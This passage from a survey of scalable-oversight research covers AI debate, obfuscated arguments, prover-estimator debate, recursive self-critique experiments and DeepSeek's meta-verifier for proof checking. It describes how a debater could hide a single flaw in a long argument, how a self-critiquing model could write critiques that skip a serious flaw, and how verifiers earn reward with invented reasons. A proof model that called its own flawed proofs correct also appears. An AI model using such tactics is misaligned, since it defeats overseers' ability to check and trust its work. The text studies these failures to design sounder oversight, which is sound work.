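Exactly one of the four claims is false, whatever the truth about $A$, $B$ and $C$. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of claims, so ten rounds in total produce 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is still false.

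### One wrong step in 1,000

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. Checking 30 different steps raises the chance to 3%, and an even chance requires checking 500. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses such random checks as evidence for a claim, because a check of one of $J$ requirements has at least a $1/J$ chance of exposing a fault however the model answers. When $J$ is large, each check adds very little evidence.

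Bob can object that one of the steps is wrong. His critique is true and as serious as a critique can be, but the judge can't confirm it without going through the whole argument. If the judge asks about any particular step, an honest Bob has to say that it is 99.9% likely to be right. Alice says that it is right, and a judge who checks the step will almost always agree with her.

The judge can't rely on Bob's objection alone, because a dishonest Bob could make the same objection to an argument with 1,000 correct steps. If the judge accepts objections that don't name a step, no long argument can win, but if the judge rejects them, every well-built obfuscated argument wins. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about their physics problems were also long and could also fail because of a single error. Two of these arguments had reached about 30 claims when less than half of each was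 written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, a requirement the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

Bob might try to explain why he can't find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. Quick tests prove that it has prime factors without finding them. Alice denies that it has any. She picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. To know which of the two claims is false, Bob would have to factor the number, which is believed to be infeasible. But he can point out that factoring is known to be hard, so his failure to produce a factor is no evidence that there isn't one. A judge might well accept this, so Barnes and Christiano don't regard the example as a real threat to debate.

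In physics, Bob's explanation may be much harder to defend. Barnes imagines an expert who has solved many problems and feels that the other side's approach will get messy. The expert may be right, but a judge without that experience cannot check.

This limits what a longer exchange of critiques can achieve. Halving a 1,000-step argument about ten times leaves one step that the judge can check, but finding it correct is almost no evidence about the other 999. The debate depends on whether there is a flaw anywhere in the argument. Bob can support his claim that there is one by criticising Alice's method, Alice can criticise his critique, and so on, but extra levels help only if one of them produces a claim that the judge can settle and that bears on the conclusion.

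Barnes expects the same problem in a relative of recursive reward modeling called iterated amplification, where a model answers a hard question by combining answers to easier sub-questions. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument there is a set of sub-questions that includes some the model can't answer.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for somebody to find a single flaw, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are. For example, if a 1,000-step argument can reach a wrong conclusion only when at least 100 steps are wrong, 30 random checks would find one of those errors about 96% of the time. But they believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. In 2025, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the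 things debate needs before training would reward the right behaviour.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave one reply in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. "Doubly-efficient" means efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must be able to win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge may consult human judgment only a fixed number of times, however long the solution is.

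The basic method is cross-examination, in which Alice writes out all $T$ steps of her solution and the judge checks only the one Bob challenges. In this version, some steps may require human judgment. Alice predicts what a person would say at each of these, and the judge asks a person at most once.

They prove that the honest side always wins and needs only on the order of $T\log T$ computing steps. In the 1,000-step argument, Bob can read every step and name the wrong one because the method assumes that both debaters can predict a person's verdict on each step. This assumption rules out obfuscated arguments. A person couldn't judge the step "RSA-2048 has no factor below $X$", so Alice would have to write out the supporting divisions, which she could never finish.

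People don't always agree, so in a second version Alice predicts how likely a person is to say yes. In one example, the debaters review studies of caffeine and learning, and Alice excludes a study because she predicts a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks a number of raters and sides with Alice if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

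Small errors in many predictions could still add up to a wrong answer. The proof therefore requires that if no prediction is off by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K\delta$. The number of human judgments grows with $K^2$ and doesn't depend on the length of the solution. With the constants in the published method, however, even $K=1$ requires roughly 20 million judgments, so the theorem is better read as a result about how that number grows than as an estimate of how many judgments to collect in practice.

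A more basic limitation is that somebody has to write out the whole solution in steps that people can judge. A model may have learned a shortcut that gives the right answer quickly but can't be checked by any person. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers what happens when the checkable version is too long to write. Suppose a solution has 1,000 steps that only the models can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Bob picks one of the first 1,000 and Alice expands only that one, they need about 2,000. But Alice can now include steps that neither she nor Bob can evaluate, with exactly one of those steps wrong, and Bob again doesn't know which to pick.

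The same post suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on. If she claims to know that a huge number has no factors, he multiplies two large primes and shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy says that this number has no factors either, Bob reveals the primes to show that it is wrong. This works only if Bob can make up problems with known solutions that Alice can't distinguish from real ones. The post gives a counterexample from cryptography, a type of puzzle for which it is hard to produce even one example with its solution. One of the researchers added in the discussion that they did not know how to make the method work in general.

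### Giving each step a probability

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues no longer require Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

Alice, the prover, starts by answering a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. Each of the following $d$ rounds then examines one claim, starting with the original question:

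1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too low, about right or too high. This sets $a$ to 1, 0 or −1.
2. She splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A trusted random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false, and the result determines whether the original claim would be true ($m=1$) or false ($m=0$).
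5. Alice picks one sub-claim for the next round. Bob's probability for it carries over.

After the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

If $\hat p$ is Bob's probability for the claim, Alice's reward in a round with $k$ rounds still to come before the judge's verdict, counting the current one, is

$$r^k\,a\,(m-\hat p)$$

and Bob loses the same amount. For example, if Bob gives a claim 90% but then gives its sub-claims probabilities that together imply 60%, an Alice who said "too high" earns $0.3\,r^k$ on average. The judge's verdict has $k=0$ and therefore the full weight of 1. Alice also gets $r^{d+1}$ at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

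The factor $r$ is $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to mistakes about its parts. With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, the weights are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, followed by 1 for the judge's verdict. Because the weights grow, once Bob has to contradict himself or face the judge, an honest Alice recovers more than she has lost.

The argument with one wrong step in 1,000 shows why obfuscation no longer pays. Suppose Alice splits it into ten parts three times, and neither player has any idea where the flaw is. Bob knows that the conclusion is false and gives it 0%:

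| After split | Steps in each part | Bob's probability that a part is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 10 | 99% |
| 3 | 1 | 99.9% |

Bob can choose combinations that make these numbers consistent. After the first split, for instance, he says that exactly one of the ten parts is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong. The judge finds the last step correct 99.9% of the time, as Bob predicted, so Alice earns nothing on average whether she says "too high" or "too low". Bob can now win by saying that each step is very probably right but one of them is wrong, which was useless to him in an ordinary debate.

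Alice could profit if she knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. The proof prevents this by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy as part of his computation, so he can use whatever she knows. This assumption is more plausible if both players are copies of the same model.

### Why the argument has to be stable

An honest Alice also has to be able to win, but a dishonest Bob can use the same probabilities against her. If all 1,000 steps are right, he can still claim that exactly one is wrong. His probability for the last step is then off by only 0.1 percentage points, too little for Alice to earn much from his mistake.

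Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. Suppose Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if such errors can change the verdict on the main claim with probability at most

$$\rho\,\varepsilon$$

at every point the debate might reach. Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. For a claim that needs all ten of its parts to be true, $\rho$ is 10, because ten separate chances of error can add up.

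The researchers prove two main results. If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is $\rho$-stable, she can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to

$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can make smaller by computing more. This limit on Alice's reward holds even if her arguments are unstable. It follows that if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, her best choice is to answer nearly every question correctly. The 2025 version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. A July 2026 version, with three additional authors, corrects the error.

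The same safeguard makes the method reject true arguments that depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. Setting $\rho$ to 10 in the example would let an honest Alice win, but her guaranteed reward would be only 1/10,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal. With three rounds, this is about 64 debates if $\rho$ is 4 and 1,000 if $\rho$ is 10. Needing 1,000 debates is no better than having Bob challenge parts at random. They suggest that debaters could instead support mathematical claims with computer-checked proofs and use probabilities for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

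Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a similar condition can make the second debater unnecessary. If an answer stays the same when a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human judgments behind it are wrong, a single model can prove the answer to a judge who checks only about $1/\varepsilon$ judgments. They argue that because people make mistakes, an answer that depends on every judgment being right isn't very meaningful. They also cite a proof that no such method works for all computations. If the outcome depends on every judgment, the judge may have to check them all, so arguments for such an outcome still need somebody who can find the flaw.

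### Whether training finds the good strategies

The theorems about prover-estimator debate describe what good players would do, but not how to train them. To prove that a suitable Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a procedure that repeatedly corrects his probabilities. Nobody could run it, because each correction requires the true answers. Training would have to find such a Bob in some other way.

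Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small language models. They used multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. For each question, the prover defended the claim that a particular answer was correct. Both players started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claims.

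After every batch of debates, the researchers trained the estimator to minimize the squared error $(y-p)^2$ between its probabilities $p$ and the judge's verdicts $y$. They trained the prover after every fifth batch with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers. They updated the estimator more often so that it could adapt to the prover's current strategy, as the theory requires.

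Neither player learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its squared error kept fluctuating widely. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its measured distance from the original model barely changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although training the larger one for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%.

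Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have a good equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player has reason to change, without training reaching it. They consider this failure structural rather than a result of using small models, but say it doesn't refute the theory.

The general conclusion is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence that this particular method can't be trained. The 1-billion-parameter prover was updated once every five rounds, at most 20 times in total, and it barely changed. It seems more likely that it failed to learn anything than that it learned a bad strategy. The debates were also too shallow for serious obfuscation, which Guan and Hou did not measure. Kenton and colleagues did improve a model's answers through debate training, using a much stronger model and a simpler form of debate, so such training problems aren't inevitable, but they didn't test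 obfuscated arguments either.

Guan and Hou propose starting again with final claims that a program can check, so that the judge's verdicts are reliable. They would train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, then train both players together. Once that works, they would test it on long arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

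## Experiments with critiques of critiques

Debate and recursive reward modeling both need later judgments to be easier than earlier ones. Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied whether RLHF teaches models to mislead raters, tested this assumption in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They state two hypotheses:

1. Critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing an answer.
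2. The same holds at every further level, so critiquing a critique of a critique is easier still.

The reasoning is that checking something is usually easier than producing it, so checking a critique should usually be easier than writing one. If both hypotheses are true, people who can't judge a model's answer can turn to critiques of it, then to critiques of those critiques, and so on until they reach something they can judge.

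### Two outputs at a time

At each level, a judge compares two outputs from the level below:

| Level | What the judge compares | What else the judge can see |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | nothing | the question |
| Critique | two answers | the question |
| Second order | two critiques | the question and both answers |
| Third order | two second-order critiques | the question, both answers and both critiques |

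A critique here is a reasoned verdict on two answers that ends with the critic's own choice of answer. The critic may side with either answer, accept both, or reject both and argue for another option.

The human experiments involved 32 participants and 64 multiple-choice questions for each task, in subjects such as mathematics, English and Chinese. Participants could not look anything up and were told to prioritize clear reasoning over accuracy.

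In one example from the guidelines, the task is to pick which of four options does not illustrate the value of passing on the traditional crafts described in a Chinese text. The first answer is A, the use of farm tools such as ploughs. The second is B, the making of medical pottery, because the text mentions pottery only for eating and daily life. Two critics choose B. A second-order judge agrees and notices that one critic gave a poor reason for rejecting A, but says this doesn't matter because B is clearly right.

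When two critics disagree about which answer is right, the second-order judge has to answer the same question they did. The judge's task can be easier only because the critics have given reasons. In this example, the reasons help a great deal because anyone can look up what the text says about pottery. A critic who wrote only that B seemed more plausible would not have made the judge's task any easier.

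### People judging people

The clearest gains came on mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. People answered these questions correctly 66.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.5% for critiques of the answers, 90.6% for critiques of those critiques, and 93.8% for a third round of critiques.

With 64 questions, each question is worth 1.6 percentage points. The standard error is about 6 points for a score in the sixties and 3 to 4 points for a score above 90%. Comparisons between levels are somewhat more precise than these errors suggest, because every level used the same questions. The rise from 66.3% to 90.6% amounts to more than 15 questions and is too large to be luck. The last step amounts to two questions. Even if the third-order judges corrected two answers and introduced no errors, chance alone would produce a result that good one time in four.

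Higher levels also use more work. A third-order critique depends on two answers, two critiques and two second-order critiques, so it takes seven pieces of work in all. Asking seven people for an answer and taking the most common one would use as many. Xueru Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with majority votes that took a similar amount of effort. Their tests with models show how the accounting works:

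| Method | Answers | Critiques | Second-order critiques | Third-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on answers | 7 | – | – | – |
| Vote on critiques | 2 | 5 | – | – |
| Vote on second-order critiques | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Single third-order critique | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On the English test, second-order critiques were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 60.8% for an effort-matched vote on ordinary critiques. Asking more people to critique the answers would therefore have worked about as well as asking people to judge critiques.

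### Accuracy can rise without the task getting easier

These scores measure whether a judge reached the right answer to the exam question, not whether the judge rated the critiques correctly. In the crafts example, the second-order judge spotted a weak argument, but this had no effect on the score. The guidelines' example of poor work, in which the judge writes only that the critics are correct and the answer is B, would get the same score.

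Judging whether an argument reached the right verdict can be much easier than explaining what is wrong with its reasoning. The experts in FindTheFlaws could usually do the first but often couldn't do the second.

Rising accuracy also doesn't show that each level is easier than the one below. Suppose a judge keeps an answer that both inputs share, picks the right one with probability $s$ when only one is right, and never recovers when both are wrong. If a share $p$ of the inputs is right and their errors are unrelated, the share of right answers at the next level is

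$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)s$$

This is higher than $p$ whenever $s$ is above one half. Accuracy therefore keeps rising even if choosing between conflicting outputs is equally hard at every level. Setting $s$ to 80% throughout comes close to the Gaokao results:

| Level | Reported accuracy | Accuracy if $s$ is always 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 66.3% (starting value) |
| Critique | 82.5% | 79.7% |
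| Second order | 90.6% | 89.4% |
| Third order | 93.8% | 95.1% |

None of the differences exceeds two questions. The formula is too simple to show that the difficulty was constant. Two critics who have read the same answers will often make the same mistake, and everyone may get a hard question wrong. If errors overlap in this way, judges see fewer disagreements they can resolve, so they must have resolved them more reliably than the formula suggests or sometimes rejected two wrong inputs. But the Gaokao results are what we would expect from repeated, fairly good choices, even if judges never rejected two wrong inputs.

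Xueru Wen and colleagues suggest three reasons why higher levels should help. Judges can concentrate on general principles instead of details, earlier critiques organise the problem, and comparing two things is easier than assessing one. The benefit of comparison could explain why critiquing beats answering, but not the later gains, because critics are already comparing two answers. Earlier critiques probably help, but they would also help somebody who used them to solve the problem without judging which critique was better.

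A more direct test would use critiques whose validity researchers already know, such as critiques of programs with planted bugs. Judges at each level would rate the critiques themselves, and some judges would see only the level immediately below. If their ratings became more accurate at higher levels, that would be much stronger evidence that higher-order critique is easier.

### People judging models

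For oversight, it matters more whether people can judge the work of a model that is better than they are at the task. In a second experiment, Qwen2.5 models wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and a person made only the final judgment. People answering alone did worse than the models, even though the smaller model got only 46.1% on Gaokao mathematics and people in the first experiment got 66.3%. The questions or the participants seem to have differed between the experiments, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

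With the 7-billion-parameter model, the results on Gaokao mathematics were:

| Level | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of people judging the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 46.1% | – |
| Critique | 47.7% | 53.1% |
| Second order | – | 56.3% |

People who read two of the model's answers did better than the model had, even though they were worse at answering the questions on their own. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because it suggests that a weaker judge can improve on a stronger model's work. The margin is small, though, as people critiquing answers beat the model's answers by the equivalent of four or five questions, and moving from critiques to critiques of critiques gained two more.

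The improvement usually stopped at the second order. In three of the four settings where people judged models, accuracy fell at the third order, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the task keeps getting easier. These differences are small and may be noise. The models' second-order critiques may also have been too poor to help, so that the person making the final judgment had more to read but little more useful information.

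Judging did become faster, and participants became more confident. On TEM4, an exam for English majors at Chinese universities, completion time with the 72-billion-parameter model fell from 22.4 minutes for answering to 15.5 for second-order critiques. On mathematics with the same model, participants' average confidence rose from 2.19 to 3.63. But somebody who simply adopted the conclusion of two critics who agreed would also finish sooner and feel more confident. Higher confidence helps oversight only if accuracy also rises, and accuracy mostly didn't rise at the third order.

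### Models judging models

The AI-only experiments differ between versions of the paper. In the revised version, the main experiment trains a reward model, and an appendix covers models that judge one another's work without extra training.

The tests in the appendix used five sets of questions on mathematics, science, general knowledge and reading. In most cases, critiques of any order struggled to beat the models' first answers. Xueru Wen and colleagues conclude that current models may have limited ability to critique themselves. They give detailed scores for two models, on questions that the model had answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time:

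| Model and questions | Answer | Critique | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU-Pro | 22.3% | 33.0% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, BoolQ | 31.4% | 32.6% | 29.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU-Pro | 34.7% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, BoolQ | 26.0% | 27.1% | 26.5% | 28.2% |

MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions with up to ten options, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short texts. Gemma improved by more than ten points on MMLU-Pro when it first compared two answers, then lost about a point over the next two levels. Qwen gained about two points in total on each set. All the BoolQ scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, because the selection left only questions that the model often got wrong.

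These questions do show one advantage of critiques over voting. Voting among seven of Qwen's answers on BoolQ lowered its accuracy from 26.0% to 20.4%, because voting amplifies the most common mistake. A single third-order critique, which took the same number of outputs, reached 28.2%. A critic can choose a minority answer that has the better argument, although Qwen rarely did so on these questions.

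When both inputs were wrong, models rarely found the right answer. Higher levels therefore mostly select among the answers they receive, as in the simple formula. A model that selects well can make better use of correct work, but it rarely corrects a mistake that every earlier output shares. Much of the difference between Qwen and Gemma came from how well they picked the correct input when only one was correct.

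The instructions may have made this worse. They told the first critic to identify which person's answer was correct, which implied that one of them was. In the sample exchange for the third order, both reviewers and both judges agree, and the sample response accepts their conclusion based on "this consensus". A model that follows this example will tend to defer to earlier judges, even though the extra level is meant to catch their mistakes.

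The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so their low scores are poor evidence about what models can do now. The problem of shared mistakes applies to stronger judges too, because a judge given two wrong critiques still needs some other source of information.

### Training a reward model on higher-order critiques

The main AI-only experiment tests whether higher-order critiques provide a better training signal. One model solves mathematics problems and critiques its own work up to a chosen level. A critic, which may be smaller or larger than that model, then makes the final comparison. Xueru Wen and colleagues used these final critiques to train a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They then used it to pick the best of several solutions to each of 512 test problems.

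They measured the result as performance recovered:

$$\frac{\text{share of problems where the chosen solution is right}}{\text{share of problems where at least one solution is right}}$$

If at least one solution is correct on 80% of problems and the reward model picks a correct one on 60% of all problems, the score is 75%. The score separates the reward model's skill at choosing solutions from the skill of the model that wrote them.

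Higher-order critiques generally worked better than direct ones when the model being supervised was larger than its 7-billion-parameter critic, but direct critique worked better when the critic was the stronger model. Xueru Wen and colleagues think a strong model's self-critiques give a weak critic useful signals, while a weak model's self-critiques can mislead a strong critic.

This supports using higher levels in the situation that matters for oversight, where the judge is weaker than the model. However, the weak critic may benefit mainly because the strong model has already done most of the judging. If so, the result depends on the quality of the strong model's critiques and doesn't show that comparing critiques is easier than comparing answers. The critic also had to choose one of two outputs, so it could not report that the strong model had made the same mistake in both.

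### When the model critiques itself

Models are often worse at critiquing their own work than that of other models. The Decoder's *Most AI models fail at self criticism* covers tests with the RealCritic benchmark, also on older models. Most models did worse after critiquing their own solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini was the exception, improving by 3.3% on average. Every model improved when it critiqued other models' solutions, and o1-mini gained 15.6%.

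The same tests included repeated rounds of critique and correction. In each new round the model criticises a revised answer, whereas in higher-order critique it criticises an earlier critique. Most of the benefit again came early. According to The Decoder, models such as Llama and Mistral stopped improving or got worse after the first round, while o1-mini improved for three rounds and levelled off at about 67% accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B improved steadily but never matched o1-mini.

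Self-critique is riskier still if the model has a reason to hide its mistakes. A critic in a debate wins by exposing the other side's errors, but in recursive self-critiquing the supervised model writes both the answer and the lower-level critiques, and nothing rewards it for revealing a flaw. It could write two critiques that disagree about a trivial point and both ignore a serious flaw. A person comparing them would choose the better critique and still accept a bad answer. Xueru Wen and colleagues acknowledge that outputs could be designed to get past the chain of critiques and that the method could create false confidence in oversight. Their experiments used models that were not trying to mislead anyone, so they don't show how well people would judge the answers of a model that was.

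## Meta-verifiers: training a model to check the checker

The experiments with recursive self-critiquing scored judges on whether they reached the right answer, so a judge could do well while giving poor reasons. This is a bigger problem when the score is also the training reward, because the reasons can get worse without the reward falling. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by training a model to rate the critiques themselves.

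### Right scores for the wrong reasons

Shao and colleagues at the AI company DeepSeek wanted to train a model to write mathematical proofs. Many proof problems have no numerical answer that a program could check, so they trained a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws it finds and gives the proof a score $s'$. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0.

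They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The verifier's reward was then

$$R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}},\qquad R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

where $s$ is the expert's score. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

Neither term depends on which flaws the verifier describes. Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by $x-y$ without ruling out $x=y$, and the expert gives it 0. The verifier earns the full reward if it also gives the proof 0, even if it bases that score on an imaginary mistake in the last line.

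### A reward for real flaws

To fix this, experts scored the quality of each of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the verifier's score. It is instructed to give 0 if every reported flaw is false and 0.5 if only some are. An analysis with no false flaws gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly expressed or its score doesn't fit its findings.

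The meta-verifier's rating, $R_{\text{meta}}$, then became part of the verifier's reward:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms multiply, a verifier can't make up for an invented flaw by getting the score right. If the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, four analyses of the faulty proof earn these rewards:

| Analysis | Score given | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
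|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It may divide by zero" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The last line is wrong" (false) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both claims | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "No flaws" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that meta-verification can't catch a false report of "no flaws", because the instructions tell the meta-verifier to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. The verifier loses its reward in this example only because an expert has already scored the proof. The reward also doesn't require the verifier to find every flaw, so the analysis in the first row would still earn 1 if the proof had a second fatal flaw.

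With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses of held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise may come from exploiting the meta-verifier's mistakes. Using held-out proofs doesn't rule this out, because the verifier could exploit the same mistakes on new proofs. New expert ratings of the analyses would be better evidence.

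Mathematicians graded the finished system's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proof of every fully solved problem had passed 64 separate checks. The verifier was clearly a useful guide on contest problems, but these results don't separate the meta-verifier's contribution from that of the other training.

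Meta-verification also helped to train the model that writes the proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They changed its reward to

$$R_{\text{format}}\times(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}})$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, and the last two terms rate the model's assessment of its own work. A worthless proof now earns 0.24 if the model correctly explains what is wrong with it, but nothing if the model calls it perfect.

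### Labelling proofs without experts

As the proof writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. Expert scoring is slow, and Shao and colleagues eventually replaced it with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes $m$ separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
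3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis of any score is valid, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

With $n=8$, $m=5$ and $k=2$, for example, the procedure would treat four proofs as follows:

| Proof | Scores in the eight analyses | Checks that confirm the reported flaws | Label |
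|---|---|---|---|
| A | six 1s, two 0s | 4 of 5 and 3 of 5 | 0 |
| B | seven 1s, one 0 | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| C | seven 1s, one 0 | 5 of 5 | none |
| D | four 1s, three 0.5s, one 0 | 5 of 5 for each 0.5, and 1 of 5 for the 0 | none |

Proof C probably has a fatal flaw, but only one analysis found it. For proof D, the false alarm has the lowest score, so the procedure doesn't use the three confirmed reports of a smaller flaw.

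Shao and colleagues used only automatic labels in their last two rounds of training, and their quality checks showed that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. A label of 0 or 0.5 is based on flaws that the meta-verifier has confirmed, but a label of 1 means only that no flaw was found, so its reliability depends on how thoroughly the verifier searched.

### How much repeated checks can find

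Suppose that each analysis has a 30% chance of catching a particular fatal flaw. If the eight analyses are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is

$$1-0.7^8\approx 94\%$$

If the meta-verifier makes no mistakes and $k=2$, the proof has a 74% chance of correctly getting 0, a 20% chance of getting no label because only one analysis finds the flaw, and a 6% chance of wrongly getting 1.

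Repeated analyses also produce more false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw in a good proof, eight of them will report at least one 57% of the time. Meta-verification makes it practical to run so many analyses.

The 94% figure assumes that the analyses are independent. Suppose instead that the verifier catches half of all fatal flaws 60% of the time and never catches the other half. A single analysis still catches 30% of flaws on average, but eight together catch only 50%, as do a hundred.

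*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives the resulting limit. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, and let $b$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier never catches. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, then however many checks it makes, the share of accepted answers that are right can't exceed

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}$$

If 70% of proofs are right and the verifier can't detect half of the fatal flaws, at most 82% of the proofs it accepts will be right. With eight independent checks that each catch 30% of flaws, about 98% of accepted proofs would be right.

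### Why there is no third level

Shao and colleagues don't train another model to check the meta-verifier. One justification is that the meta-verifier learns from expert ratings, so its standard doesn't come from another model. Another is their argument that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one and takes fewer examples to learn.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested the second claim on research-level proofs. They had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b judge either a whole proof or whether one proposed error invalidates it. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one. The model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on proposed errors, where guessing would score 0.5. The two tests contain different cases, and some of the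 proposed errors may have been easy to dismiss, but this is still much more direct evidence than the agreement rates among raters.

The experts rated analyses by the initial verifier, but later verifiers assess better proofs with subtler errors, so the meta-verifier increasingly judges claims unlike those the experts saw. The meta-verifier's training also has the same loophole that the meta-verifier was meant to close. Shao and colleagues rewarded it for the right format and for matching the expert's quality score, and nobody rated its reasons. This matters less than it did for the verifier, because the verifier's reward uses only the meta-verifier's score. However, anyone relying on the meta-verifier's explanations would need a third level of checking.

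Human ratings aren't the only possible anchor. *LeanPRM* (2026), for example, trains verifiers of ordinary written proofs on labels from a formal proof checker.

### Comparing critiques with expert notes

A meta-verifier can also detect missed flaws if it is given an expert's findings. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at university level. Experts read each proof to the end, because model-written proofs often contain a harmless error before a fatal one. They noted both the fatal errors and the smaller ones that a local correction would fix.

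The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, compares each critique with the expert's notes. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. When the same model verified the proofs without notes, it rejected only 32% of the invalid ones for the right reasons. Much like the known answers in tests with inserted bugs, the notes turn a hard mathematical judgment into a comparison of two texts.

The comparison also shows how often a right verdict comes with a poor critique:

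| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

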